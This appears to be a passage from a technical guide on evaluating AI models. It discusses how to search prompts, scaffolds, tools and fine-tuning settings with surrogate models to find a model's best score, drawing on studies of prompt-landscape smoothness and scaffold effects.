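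### Telling noise from ruggedness

Many programs estimate the noise level from the scores, but this can't separate noise from ruggedness if the evaluator tests each configuration only once. Suppose each true score is the sum of a smooth part, which similar configurations share, and a part unique to that configuration with variance $\tau^2$. The unique part, like noise with variance $\sigma_n^2$, adds only to the diagonal of the covariance matrix, so the model fits the scores equally well however the software divides the sum $\tau^2 + \sigma_n^2$ between them.

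The division between noise and a configuration's unique part affects which configuration looks best. For example, a configuration might score 60% when its smooth part, estimated from its neighbours, is 45%, and the combined standard deviation of noise and the unique part is 7 points.

| Assumption | Unique part | Noise | Estimated true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All noise | 0 | 7 | 45% |
| Both | 5 | 4.9 | 52.7% |
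| All ruggedness | 7 | 0 | 60% |

Software that attributes all variation in scores to noise would miss a configuration that may really be much better than its neighbours. Two similar wordings with the same true score might get 45% and 55% by chance, and software that assumes zero noise would treat that gap as a real difference.

Testing some configurations twice separates the noise from the part unique to each configuration, because only the noise changes between tests. Binois, Gramacy and Ludkovski (2016), in *Practical heteroskedastic Gaussian process modeling for large simulation experiments*, stress the importance of such repeats and show how to use them to save computation. Repeating ten configurations would cost $1,840, a quarter of the example's budget, and would still leave the noise estimate uncertain by about 22%. For pass rates, it is cheaper to set the noise level with the formula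 and use a few repeats as a check.

Noise also makes smoothness harder to detect. Suppose the true scores of similar configurations have a correlation of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 10 points across the space. Noise of 4.9 points would lower the measured correlation to 0.73. The spread from wording alone may be much smaller than 10 points, since Hua and colleagues found standard deviations of about 1 point on ARC-Challenge. If it were 2 points for a model that solves half of 100 tasks, and the noise were independent, the measured scores of similar wordings would have a correlation of only 0.14 even if their true scores were identical. With 1,000 tasks, the correlation would be 0.62.

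## Do similar prompts perform similarly?

Researchers have only recently begun to measure how quickly the scores of two prompts diverge as the prompts become less similar. In a 2026 experiment with three tasks, scores stayed correlated over a distance almost four times as long on one task as on the other two. A 2025 experiment found opposite patterns in two sets of prompts for the same task. Both experiments measured the distance between embeddings, which changes with meaning but probably very little with formatting.

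### Autocorrelation and the semivariogram

Both measures start from a list of prompts with known scores and a distance between every pair. This is usually cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two prompts' embeddings. It is 0 if the embeddings point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. The researcher groups the pairs by distance and calculates one number for each group.

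Autocorrelation is the average correlation between the scores of prompts about a distance $d$ apart:

$$\rho(d) = \frac{1}{|P_d|}\sum_{(i,j) \in P_d} \frac{(a_i - \mu)(a_j - \mu)}{\sigma^2},$$

where $P_d$ is the set of pairs at that distance, $a_i$ is the score of prompt $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of all the scores. The semivariogram, which geostatisticians use for things like the ore content of rock, is half the average squared difference:

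$$\gamma(d) = \frac{1}{2|P_d|}\sum_{(i,j) \in P_d} (a_i - a_j)^2.$$

If the mean and variance are the same everywhere, then $\gamma(d) = \sigma^2(1 - \rho(d))$, so one curve rises as the other falls.

The three invented wordings from earlier show where the semivariogram and autocorrelation differ. A scores 50%, B scores 48% and C scores 30%. A and B are at an embedding distance of 0.1 from each other, and C is 0.6 away from both. The semivariogram is 2 squared points at a distance of 0.1 and 181 at 0.6. The autocorrelation is 0.48 at 0.1 and −0.99 at 0.6. It is negative at 0.6 because A and B score above the overall average and C scores below it.

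In *SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026), the prompts from each automatic search method formed a cluster with its own average score, which produced spurious negative correlations. *SAGE* therefore used the semivariogram, which doesn't need an overall average. Clusters can still affect it, because a difference between two clusters' average scores raises the curve at the distance between the clusters.

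Researchers then fit a smooth curve to the points. Zhu and colleagues used the exponential model,

$$\gamma(d) = c_0 + c_1\big(1 - e^{-d/a}\big).$$

The curve starts at the noise floor $c_0$ (the "nugget" in geostatistics), which is half the average squared difference in performance between almost identical prompts. It rises to a plateau of $c_0 + c_1$ (the "sill"), where the distance between prompts no longer matters. The range $a$ controls how quickly the curve reaches the plateau.

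Suppose $c_0$ is 25 squared points, $c_1$ is 75 and $a$ is 0.2. The correlation between two prompts' measured scores is then 0.75 if the prompts are almost identical, 0.28 at a distance of 0.2 and 0.04 at a distance of 0.6. Without the noise floor, the correlation would start at 1 and fall to 0.37 at a distance of 0.2.

The noise floor includes both measurement noise and any real difference between prompts that the distance doesn't capture, though Zhu and colleagues describe it as measurement noise only. The curve can't separate the two, for the same reason that a Gaussian process can't separate noise from a configuration's unique part when the evaluator tests each configuration once.

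A fitted curve can also serve as a kernel. The cosine distance between two embeddings of length 1 is half their squared straight-line distance, so $e^{-d/a}$ is the squared exponential kernel with a length scale of $\sqrt{a}$. The noise floor $c_0$ goes on the diagonal of the kernel matrix.

### One task, two sets of prompts

Hintze (2025), in *Characterizing Fitness Landscape Structures in Prompt Engineering*, measured autocorrelation on an error-detection task. Each of the 100 test cases had a correct statement and a copy containing one error, such as placing the building of the Great Wall in the Tang dynasty instead of the Ming. The errors fell into ten categories, including grammar, logic, arithmetic and physics. One Llama 3.2 model looked for errors, and another graded its answers against the truth.

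The two sets of prompts were very different:

- **Template prompts.** Every prompt asked the model to check the next statement and pay attention to certain categories of error. With ten categories that are each mentioned or not, there are 1,024 prompts.
- **Diverse prompts.** A search program rewrote existing prompts and favoured versions whose embeddings were far from their nearest neighbours. This produced 1,000 prompts.

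The correlation between template prompts fell smoothly with distance. Among diverse prompts, the correlation was low at short distances, peaked at a cosine distance of about 0.3, and then declined. Hintze concludes that template prompts form a smooth landscape and diverse prompts form a rugged one, so the landscape depends on the method of generating prompts as well as on the task.

The labels are misleading for anyone fitting a surrogate, because the "smooth" landscape of template prompts was harder to predict at any distance, at least from a single neighbour. The plotted correlations reach only about 0.15 for the template prompts, compared with 0.5 or 0.6 for the diverse ones. A correlation of 0.15 with a tested prompt lowers the standard deviation of a prediction by about 1%, while 0.5 lowers it by 13%.

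Noise could explain most of this. The template prompts' scores cluster around 50%, the score expected from guessing when half the statements are correct. Judging by the height of Hintze's histogram, their standard deviation is about 3 points, and chance alone can produce up to 3.5 points on 200 such judgments. If the true scores varied by 1.5 points and the noise was 3 points, the measured scores of pairs of prompts with identical true scores would have a correlation of only 0.2. Mentioning categories of error may therefore have barely affected the model, which would also explain why the scores change so gradually.

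The diverse prompts' scores ranged from almost 0 to over 60%. The questions had two possible answers, so a score near 0 is much worse than guessing. The lowest-scoring prompts probably led the model not to answer the question, or to answer in a form that the grader marked wrong. If so, the peak at 0.3 may mainly reflect the difference between families of prompts that work and families that don't.

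The low correlation between the closest diverse prompts is the most worrying result for surrogate models, but also the least certain. The search program favoured prompts that were far apart, so there are few close pairs, and none closer than 0.102. Close prompts can also have similar scores despite a low correlation. If all the close pairs scored between 48% and 52%, their scores could be uncorrelated even though knowing one would predict the other to within 4 percentage points. A semivariogram would have distinguished this case from ruggedness.

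The peak appeared in nearly all ten categories of error. But each category has only ten test cases, and every category used the same prompts, so the results aren't independent confirmations of the peak.

### Do small steps improve a prompt?

Hintze also simulated someone who improves a prompt by small edits. The simulation ran 100 random walks from each of the 50 worst prompts in each set. At every step, the walk moved to a random prompt within a certain cosine distance, whether or not that prompt scored better, and the simulation recorded the best score found. A walk ended after 50 steps, after ten consecutive steps without a new best score, or when no prompt was close enough.

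| | Template prompts | Diverse prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Average best score with small steps | 61% (from 46%) | about 9% |
| Step limit at which scores rose | 0.063 or less | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| Average best score with larger steps | about the same | 54% |

Hintze says this confirms that small edits work in a smooth landscape and fail in a rugged one, but both columns have simpler explanations.

The walks among diverse prompts couldn't move when the limit was below 0.102, because no two prompts were that close, so their 9% is just the average score of the 50 worst prompts. With a slightly higher limit, most prompts would still have had few neighbours or none.

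No two template prompts are more than 0.385 apart, so a walk with a higher limit on step size draws each step at random from the entire set. Those walks scored about as well as the ones that took small steps, which means the small steps gained nothing from any similarity between neighbours. A search that starts from the worst prompts and keeps the best of many scores would show an improvement even if the scores were shuffled among the prompts, and part of that improvement is luck.

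### How far correlation lasted on three tasks

Zhu and colleagues studied longer prompts on more realistic tasks. They compared two search methods with a more complex one, SAGE, in which AI agents use code to analyse a prompt's errors and then rewrite the prompt. They collected the prompts from all three methods. DeepSeek-V3.1 carried out the tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed the changes to the prompts.

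The tasks were XBRL Formula (turning descriptions of financial formulas into code), FiNER (sorting the entities in financial texts into fine-grained categories) and AppWorld (operating simulated apps as an agent). The researchers measured the cosine distance between pairs of prompt embeddings, divided the pairs into 15 groups of equal size, and fitted the exponential model to each task's training scores.

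| Task | Prompts | Training tasks | Fitted range | Correlation at 0.1 | Correlation at 0.3 | Standard deviation at the plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XBRL Formula | 85 | 500 | 0.174 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 5.9 points |
| AppWorld | 58 | 90 | 0.180 | 0.57 | 0.19 | 7.2 points |
| FiNER | 96 | 1,000 | 0.663 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 4.4 points |

Zhu and colleagues call the first two landscapes rugged and FiNER's smooth. They suggest that in FiNER, a rule that helps the model tell apart one family of categories also helps with others. Ruggedness alone didn't determine which of their three methods did best on a task.

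The search example assumed a correlation of 0.75 between two configurations that differ only in wording, which we can check using the ranges. Under the fitted curves, two prompts reach that correlation only if their embedding distance is at most 0.05 on XBRL Formula and AppWorld, or 0.19 on FiNER. So on two of the three tasks, prompts must be very close in the embedding to be as informative about each other as the example assumed.

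However, the two rugged tasks are less rugged than Zhu and colleagues' definition of the range suggests. They define the range, $a$, as the distance at which accuracy becomes "effectively uncorrelated", but the model's correlation at that distance is still $e^{-1}$, or 0.37. It falls to 0.05 only at three times the range, which is about 0.52 for XBRL Formula, 0.54 for AppWorld and 1.99 for FiNER. Cosine distance can't exceed 2, so FiNER's curve gets close to its plateau only near the maximum possible distance.

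The fitted plateau for FiNER is therefore an extrapolation. At distances well below the range, the curve is nearly a straight line with slope $c_1/a$, and doubling both $c_1$ and $a$ hardly changes it. The data are enough to tell that the curve rises slowly, but not exactly where it levels off. Zhu and colleagues give confidence intervals for the points on the curve but not for the ranges. When they repeated the FiNER fit without 13 prompts that were too long for the embedding model, the range fell only from 0.66 to 0.64.

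### The noise floor on AppWorld

The correlations in the table leave out the noise floor, and the published results don't give its value. For AppWorld, noise could be 35% to 50% of the fitted plateau, which is 0.00516 as a variance of pass rates between 0 and 1. Each AppWorld score comes from 90 tasks, so a prompt that passes 64% of them has a binomial variance of $0.64 \times 0.36/90 = 0.0026$, and one that passes 79% has 0.0018. The unoptimized and optimized prompts scored about 64% and 79% on the test set, and the estimate assumes that training scores were similar.

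If the noise floor is that high, the measured scores of two AppWorld prompts 0.1 apart have a correlation of about 0.29 to 0.37 instead of 0.57. All the prompts were tested on the same 90 tasks, which reduces the noise in the differences between them, perhaps by half. On the other two tasks, binomial noise is at most about 13% of the plateau.

Noise could also have shortened AppWorld's range. If the fitted noise floor was too low, the curve had to rise steeply at short distances to match the noisy points, and a steep rise gives a small $a$. AppWorld may look as rugged as XBRL Formula only because its scores are noisier. The 58 prompts give 1,653 pairs, or about 110 in each of the 15 groups, but these pairs come from only 58 independent scores.

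### Prompts that survived an optimizer

These ranges may not apply to other prompts, because the 58 to 96 prompts on each task were all among the two best at some point in a search. The sample therefore leaves out the weakest rewrites, which may include those where a small change hurt performance the most. If so, the landscape looks smoother in this sample than it is.

The prompts are also related, because the search methods wrote new ones by changing earlier ones. A prompt and its descendant therefore share most of their rules, which gives them similar embeddings and similar scores. A search that rewrites its own best prompts can use this similarity, but the similarity gives little information about four wordings that an evaluator wrote independently.

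The exponential curve is also limited because it can only rise, which means the correlation can only fall with distance. If the prompts had a peak at an intermediate distance like Hintze's, the fitted ranges wouldn't show it. The distances in the two studies aren't comparable either, because the studies used different embedding models, and a distance of 0.3 may represent a different amount of change in meaning in each.

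### Good prompts are common, but the best are rare

Hu, Shu and colleagues (2024) examined the landscape by eye in *Localized Zeroth-Order Prompt Optimization*. They generated 300 random prompts for each of several simple tasks, such as picking the animals out of a list, then scored the prompts with GPT-3.5 and plotted them on a map of their embeddings. Prompts that scored close to 100% were rare, but many scored above 50%. Hu and colleagues call these local optima, and they conclude that a search with a small budget should look for a good local optimum instead of the best prompt.

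The prompt search method ZOPO fits a Gaussian process to the scores of tested prompts near the current one, estimates the direction in which the score rises, and moves to the candidate closest to that direction.

The maps are weak evidence about the landscape. Every prompt that scored above 50% was counted as a local optimum, whether or not it beat its neighbours. Each score came from only 20 examples, so a prompt with a true accuracy of 40% has a 13% chance of scoring above 50%. The maps were also drawn with t-SNE, which reduces thousands of dimensions to two or three and distorts distances, especially long ones.

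The advice to settle for a good prompt also suits a user better than an evaluator. If the best prompt scores 95% and the search stops at a local optimum of 60%, the user has a prompt that works fairly well, but the evaluator has understated the model's best score by 35 points.

### The same prompts in four embeddings

Hu and colleagues provide better evidence on how much the choice of embedding matters, a question the other studies leave open. They ran ZOPO on 500 prompts for each of 20 tasks, using four different embeddings. The prompts and their true scores stayed the same, so only the distances between prompts differed. Vicuna-13B, an open model from 2023, wrote the prompts, and one of the embeddings was its hidden state at the last token.

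| Embedding | Tasks on which it was best or tied for best | Accuracy on subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna's last token | 15 | 100% |
| SBERT, a sentence-embedding model | 8 | 8% |
| OpenAI's embedding model | 5 | 95% |
| Random projection of Vicuna's | 2 | 16% |

The choice of embedding can have a large effect, as it did on the subtraction task. The same 500 prompts included at least one that solved every problem, and ZOPO found such a prompt in all three runs with Vicuna's embedding but in none with SBERT's. On most of the other tasks, the four embeddings gave results within about 10 points of each other. Hu and colleagues conclude that the best embedding depends on the task, so an evaluator can't know which one is best before testing.

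The random projection makes the comparison harder to interpret. Multiplying embeddings by a random matrix roughly preserves the relative distances between them, so the projected embedding should have worked almost as well as Vicuna's own. It did much worse, which suggests that some of the differences in the table come from the scale of the numbers, other details of the method, or luck, as there were only three runs per task.

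### Sharpness around a single prompt

Autocorrelation and the semivariogram are averages over many pairs. A landscape can be smooth on average and still have a few prompts that a small change ruins. Wan, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Magic Words*, a different team from the one behind Casmopolitan, define a measure for this case. Let $L(p)$ be the loss of prompt $p$, for example its error rate, and let $B(p, \rho)$ be the set of prompts within a distance $\rho$ of it. The sharpness-aware loss is the worst loss in that set:

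$$L_S(p, \rho) = \max_{p' \in B(p, \rho)} L(p').$$

If a prompt has an error rate of 10% and its worst close paraphrase has an error rate of 35%, the sharpness gap is 25 points. The TARE method looks for prompts whose worst paraphrase is still good. A language model generates the paraphrases and judges whether they are close enough, so TARE needs no embedding.

At each step, TARE tests only three paraphrases of a prompt on three questions, so its sharpness estimates are noisy. If every paraphrase had a true accuracy of 80% and the nine results were independent, at least one would be wrong 87% of the time, so a perfectly flat neighbourhood would usually look sharp. TARE compensates by accepting a change only if the worst paraphrase also improves on a separate validation set. Wan, Fu and colleagues report the accuracy of the prompts that TARE found, but not how sharp those prompts were.

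The TARE paper's most useful observation for a surrogate is that some parts of a prompt are more fragile than others. It divides a prompt into constraints (such as "provide only the final numerical answer"), method (such as "think step by step") and style (such as "You are a helpful counting assistant"). It reports, without giving figures, that changing a constraint often causes immediate failure, while changing the style has almost no effect. ATARE, an extension of TARE, therefore uses a distance that gives more weight to changes in the constraints. This resembles a kernel with a separate weight for each setting, except that the weights come from how a language model sorts the parts of the prompt, not from measured scores.

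Some of this fragility probably comes from scoring. Their tests counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected string exactly, so a paraphrase that makes the model write "There are three objects" instead of "3" could score zero even if the model counts just as well. Hua and colleagues' results on scoring also suggest this.

TARE looks for bad neighbours of a good prompt, whereas an evaluator worries that a mediocre prompt may have an excellent neighbour. A sharp peak in the scores is still valid evidence of what the model can do, but it is hard to find because it can't be predicted from the scores around it.

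### Why formatting can matter in a smooth landscape

The correlations that Zhu and colleagues measured suggest that similar prompts perform similarly, which seems to conflict with how much a single character can change a model's score. On MMLU, GPT-4o's scores with 30 different separators had a standard deviation of 8.8 points, although every prompt meant the same thing.

The two findings probably concern different kinds of change. Replacing a comma with a new line doesn't change what a prompt means, so it should hardly move the embedding. None of the four studies measured this, so it remains a plausible assumption. Zhu and colleagues make a similar distinction. They accept that formatting can change accuracy greatly but argue that similar instructions tend to have similar scores.

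Formatting variants would all be at the far left of a semivariogram, at distances close to 0. The 30 separators would have a semivariance of about 77 squared points there, compared with a plateau of 52 for AppWorld, the highest plateau of the three tasks. The comparison is rough, because two separators that did very badly account for much of the 77, and the model and the test were different. Still, formatting alone could raise the noise floor above the plateau that Zhu and colleagues found for changes in content.

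To the surrogate, the effect of formatting would look like noise. Suppose the content of a prompt contributes a standard deviation of 6 points, the formatting 5 points and measurement noise another 5. Two prompts with almost the same content but different formatting then have a measured correlation of

$$\frac{6^2}{6^2 + 5^2 + 5^2} \approx 0.42.$$

More test questions would reduce the measurement noise, but even without noise the correlation would be only 0.59, because formatting has a real effect that the distance can't capture.

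The evaluator can avoid this by using the same formatting for every candidate. Formatting then no longer adds to the differences between scores, and with 5 points of measurement noise the correlation rises from 0.42 to 0.59. This takes little compute, but it can miss the model's best score. With Gemma-2-9B on ARC-Challenge, an evaluator who chose any separator except the new line would have lost at least 8 points.

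It is safer to make formatting a separate categorical setting with its own term in the kernel. The embedding then has to account only for changes in content, and the surrogate can learn from the scores which formats do better. A budget of 40 tests leaves room for perhaps three or four formats. If the effects of format and content add up, a format that works well with one wording also works well with the others. They may not add up, though, since the percent sign became the best separator on CommonsenseQA only after Su and colleagues added a line to the prompt.

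## Are tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning recipes smoother than prompts?

Fine-tuning settings with a natural order, such as the learning rate, seem to be smoother than prompts. Scaffolds and tools are rougher. Replacing one with another can change a model's score by 20 to 40 points, and a broken combination can score zero. But an evaluator usually has only a handful of scaffolds to choose from, so they can test all of them, which is impossible with prompts.

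### How much the scaffold matters for one model

A scaffold, or harness, controls how the model calls tools, what stays in its context, how it learns of errors and when a run ends. Most of these are choices between unordered options. A few settings, such as the token budget, are ordered, and a large change in one of them can have little effect. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), raising Claude Opus 4.5's budget in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed its time horizon.

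Changing the whole scaffold can matter far more. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested five models with four scaffolds that work with any model, and also tested Claude in Claude Code and GPT in Codex. The table gives the percentage of 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4 that each model solved. The last two columns give the standard deviation across scaffolds and the standard deviation expected from chance alone if the results were independent.

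| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | PI | openJiuwen | Vendor's own | Standard deviation | Chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57 | 35 | 30 | 41 | 49 | 10.8 | 6.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 52 | 60 | 54 | 56 | 4.1 | 6.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 41 | 43 | 32 | 41 | – | 5.1 | 6.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 11 | 17 | 11 | 29 | – | 8.2 | 4.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3 | 10 | 6 | 8 | – | 2.7 | 3.2 |

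Only Claude's and Kimi's scores vary across scaffolds by more than chance would easily explain. The other three models may still have small real differences between scaffolds, since all the scaffolds were tested on the same tasks. After subtracting the noise, Claude's scores have a standard deviation of about 9 points across scaffolds, compared with the 4 to 7 points that Zhu and colleagues found between unrelated prompts on their three tasks.

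Li and colleagues also report that the best scaffold changed from one benchmark to another for four of the five models. Some of these changes are probably due to chance. For example, with Claude as the model, Claude Code beat OpenHands by only 1.1 points on ALE-CLI, a set of professional workflows. The exception was Kimi, which did best with openJiuwen on all three benchmarks, by 5.6 to 11.1 points.

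The gap between scaffolds is usually smaller than it is for Claude. In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran ten models with seven scaffolds on 274 office-style tasks. For nine of the models, the best and worst scaffolds differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 with OpenCode and 25.9 with Goose.

These scores give partial credit, and all-or-nothing grading widens the gaps between scaffolds. GLM-5.3's average score varied by 8.5 points across scaffolds, but the share of tasks it completed in full varied by 13.5 points. An evaluator who wants a smoother landscape can therefore guide the search with partial credit and report the share of completed tasks at the end, though the best scaffold by one measure may not be the best by the other.

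Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, registered his predictions and then compared three scaffolds on GAIA, whose questions require web searches and reading files. The largest gap was 28 points, between the 56% that Claude Opus 4.7 scored on the harder questions in a simple loop and the 84% it scored in a scaffold with a planner, an actor and a rater that reviews the work. The simple loop also had a web browser instead of the search tool and no text editor, so part of the gap may come from the difference in tools.

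### Do scaffold rankings hold across models?

If one scaffold were best for every model, evaluators could use it with a new model without testing other scaffolds. In the Harness-Bench results, six of the seven scaffolds came first with at least one model, but using OpenCode for all ten models would lower the average score by only about 1 point compared with picking the best scaffold for each. Yao and colleagues tested this more rigorously by choosing scaffolds on one set of tasks and scoring them on another. Choosing separately for each model changed the average score by at most 0.14 points, though it raised the share of fully completed tasks by about 2.6 points.

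Carrying over the best scaffold from one model to another can fail badly. On Terminal-Bench 4, OpenHands was the best scaffold for Claude and the worst for GPT, and the reverse was true of PI. Kapoor and colleagues found a similar split on a web-browsing benchmark, where Claude models did better with BrowserUse and OpenAI models with SeeAct. METR's preliminary measurements suggest that Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct, a simple loop, and GPT-5 with Triframe, which generates several possible actions and executes the one it rates highest.

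*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) uses HAL's published results to measure how well model rankings carry over from one scaffold to another. For each benchmark, it estimates the correlation between the scores that the same models would get on the same tasks with two randomly chosen scaffolds. If the scaffold affected every model equally, the correlation would be 1, apart from chance. It was 0.15 on the web-browsing benchmark and 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard. These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. The 95% interval for the lowest estimate runs from 0.004 to 0.58.

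Claude Code nearly doubled Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench Hard but lowered Opus 4.1's. Two scaffolds can therefore rank 34 models similarly even if one of them gives a badly misleading score for a particular model. This matters because an evaluator is usually interested in a single model.

The evidence conflicts on whether stronger models depend less on the scaffold. *Beyond the Model* (2026) reports that complex scaffolds add less to stronger models on SWE-bench Verified. Models with higher scores on Harness-Bench also varied less across scaffolds, with a rank correlation of −0.76. Starace predicted the same pattern but found it only on the easier questions. On the harder ones, the strongest Anthropic model had the largest gap. Strong models may vary less on easy tasks because they solve nearly all of them with any scaffold.

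### A step of 36 points on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, scored by how efficiently the player solves them. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported the model's scores with two scaffolds. The Standard scaffold lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. At maximum reasoning effort, the model scored 62.7% with the Standard scaffold, also its best score there, and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. The Provider Adapter's best score, 99.9%, came at a different effort level.

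| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Reasoning effort is an ordered setting, but in the Standard scaffold, low effort did worse than none. In the Provider Adapter, effort hardly mattered. A surrogate that adds up the effects of each setting can't represent this strong interaction. If an evaluator has tested Standard with no effort and with maximum effort, and the Provider Adapter with no effort, the overlap kernel predicts 96.7 + 62.7 − 35.2 = 124.2% for the Provider Adapter with maximum effort.

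Part of this interaction comes from the percentage scale, which stops at 100. An evaluator can fit the surrogate to the log-odds of each score, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and convert the predictions back. From the same three tests, the surrogate then predicts 98.9%, and the true score was 98.6%. The method is less accurate for low effort, where it predicts 92.0% and the true score was 98.0%.

Two settings probably explain most of the step. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) tested an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with a summary, which raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in showing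 that its models are better than their scores, but ARC Prize's own results are consistent with this. OpenAI doesn't report a score for either change alone, so it's unclear whether their effects are additive.

This suggests describing each scaffold to the surrogate as a list of switches, such as whether it keeps past reasoning, instead of by name. The surrogate can then apply what it learns about a switch to any other scaffold that has it, whereas it can't predict anything about a new scaffold from its name alone. Other switches could come from Li and colleagues' logs, such as whether commands have a time limit. But a switch's effect depends on the model. PI sets no default time limit on commands, which hardly matters for GPT-6 Astra because it sets its own limits on most of them.

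### Scaffolds that a language model rewrites

A scaffold is a program, so an evaluator can also let a language model write new versions of it. The number of options is then unlimited, so they can't all be tested. The closest evidence on such a space comes from *Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), in which six language models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo and DeepSeek-V3, wrote short algorithms for six tasks, such as planning delivery routes. Each search tested up to 2,000 algorithms and built new ones from the best so far.

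Liu and colleagues had no measure of distance between programs, so they treated two algorithms as neighbours if one was made from the other. They describe the landscapes as rugged, with many local optima of similar quality and no overall slope toward the best one. On the route-planning and packing tasks, about 80% of the algorithms scored in the best fifth of the range. When the task was to find a formula for bacterial growth, 98% were far from the best, and small changes to a formula often changed its score a lot. When the task was to drive a car up a hill, some algorithms were good and others were bad, with almost none in between.

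Liu and colleagues' results are weak evidence about scaffolds. They judged ruggedness mostly from plots and didn't measure the correlation a surrogate needs, between a program's score and its offspring's. They also rescaled the scores from best to worst, so a few terrible algorithms could push most of the others into the best fifth. A scaffold is also less fragile than a formula in some ways, because the language model inside it can work around a clumsy design.

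### Tools and thresholds

Each tool is either available or not, so ten tools give 1,024 possible tool sets. A tool's effect on a single task is often all or nothing. For example, no prompt will help a model find today's share price if it has no access to the web.

A threshold can also require two tools at once. Suppose a model solves every task for which it has the necessary tools, and 100 tasks divide like this:

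- 40 need no tools.
- 10 need only Python.
- 10 need only the web.
- 40 need both.

The model scores 40% without tools, 50% with either tool alone, and 100% with both. From the first three scores, the overlap kernel predicts 50 + 50 − 40 = 60% for both tools, which is 40 points too low. An evaluator who tries one tool at a time might decide that neither is worth adding.

Adding a tool can't make a task impossible, although the model may use it badly, so it is better to start with all the tools and remove some later. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested whether models follow banking rules. One model, Qwen3.8-flash-next, handled 93.6% of cases correctly when a reviewer checked its work, but 82.1% when it could reach the rules only through a search tool. The choice among five scaffolds made no significant difference for another model.

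A tool can also fail because the scaffold handles it badly. Li and colleagues found 34 runs in PI where the model's last command never finished, so the model got no error to react to. OpenHands stops a run after the same action fails repeatedly, which ended 55 runs. In 48 of them, Kimi K3 kept sending an edit command without the text to insert. Only one of the 55 runs scored above zero. By contrast, openJiuwen resumed 100 runs that had hit the limit on output length, and 48 of them later earned some credit.

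Kapoor and colleagues found that in about 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks, the agent ran into at least one obstacle, such as a crashed browser or a missing file. The obstacle didn't necessarily cause the failure, but an evaluator should check whether it did before treating the score as a measure of the agent's ability.

### What a sudden zero does to a smooth surrogate

When a whole configuration fails, the score of zero also affects the surrogate's predictions for configurations that work. In the search example, the average score was 40% and the standard deviation 10 points, so a zero is 4 standard deviations below average. Consider three configurations that differ only in wording, so that each pair has a correlation of 0.75. One has scored 50%. Another has scored 0% because its wording asks for an answer format that the scoring software can't read. The third is untested. Without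 noise, the surrogate predicts

$$40 + \frac{0.75}{1 + 0.75}\,\big((50 - 40) + (0 - 40)\big) \approx 27\%$$

for the third, with a standard deviation of 6 points. Without the zero, it would predict 47.5%. If the third wording really scores 50%, the surrogate is wrong by almost 4 standard deviations, and its expected improvement for that wording is practically zero. The search won't test it.

A crash distorts more predictions when the surrogate can't isolate the settings that caused it. Suppose one tool set crashes with one scaffold, whatever the wording and fine-tuning, so that 64 of the 960 configurations score zero. After one of these is tested, a surrogate with the overlap kernel lowers its prediction for other configurations by 10 points for each setting they share with the crashed one. It predicts 30% for any configuration that shares only the wording, although the wording had nothing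 to do with the crash.

A zero also distorts the surrogate's estimate of how much scores vary. If nine tests average 40% with a standard deviation of 10 points, adding one zero lowers the average to 36% and raises the standard deviation to about 15. Fitting the kernel to these scores may make the landscape look much rougher than it is, or the measurements much noisier.

Trees handle crashes better because a single split can separate the crashed configurations from the rest. But if each leaf must hold at least two tests and only one configuration crashed, it has to share a leaf with a working one. If the crashed configuration scores 0% and the working one 54%, the leaf predicts 27% for both.

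The best way to handle a crashed test is to read the logs, fix the fault and run the test again, since a crash usually doesn't reflect the model's ability. If the fault is in the configuration itself, a separate model can predict the probability $p(x)$ that a configuration will run, while the surrogate learns only from the tests that worked. The search then ranks candidates by $p(x) \cdot \mathrm{EI}(x)$, so a candidate with an expected improvement of 2 points and a 50% chance of crashing counts as 1 point. The simplest fix is to replace each crashed test's zero with the lowest score among the working configurations. This gives the crashed configurations inaccurate scores, but that hardly matters when the goal is to find the best one.

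Starace's experiment shows how much the scoring of failed runs can matter. An error in the connection to Anthropic's models ended many runs early, mostly in the two more structured scaffolds. For Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold is 14 points if the failed runs count as wrong answers and 28 if they are excluded. Excluding them could bias the result if the error was more likely on hard questions, but if they are counted, the result reflects a software fault as well as the scaffolds.

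### Fine-tuning recipes

The learning rate, the LoRA rank and the number of training examples are ordered settings, while the training method and the choice of data are categorical. Thinking Machines measured curves for the ordered settings in *LoRA Without Regret*. At high ranks, the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the training text, fell steadily during training. At lower ranks, it followed the same curve at first and then fell more slowly, and the slowdown came earlier the lower the rank. Rank and the amount of data interact in a regular way because a small correction can store only a limited amount of information.

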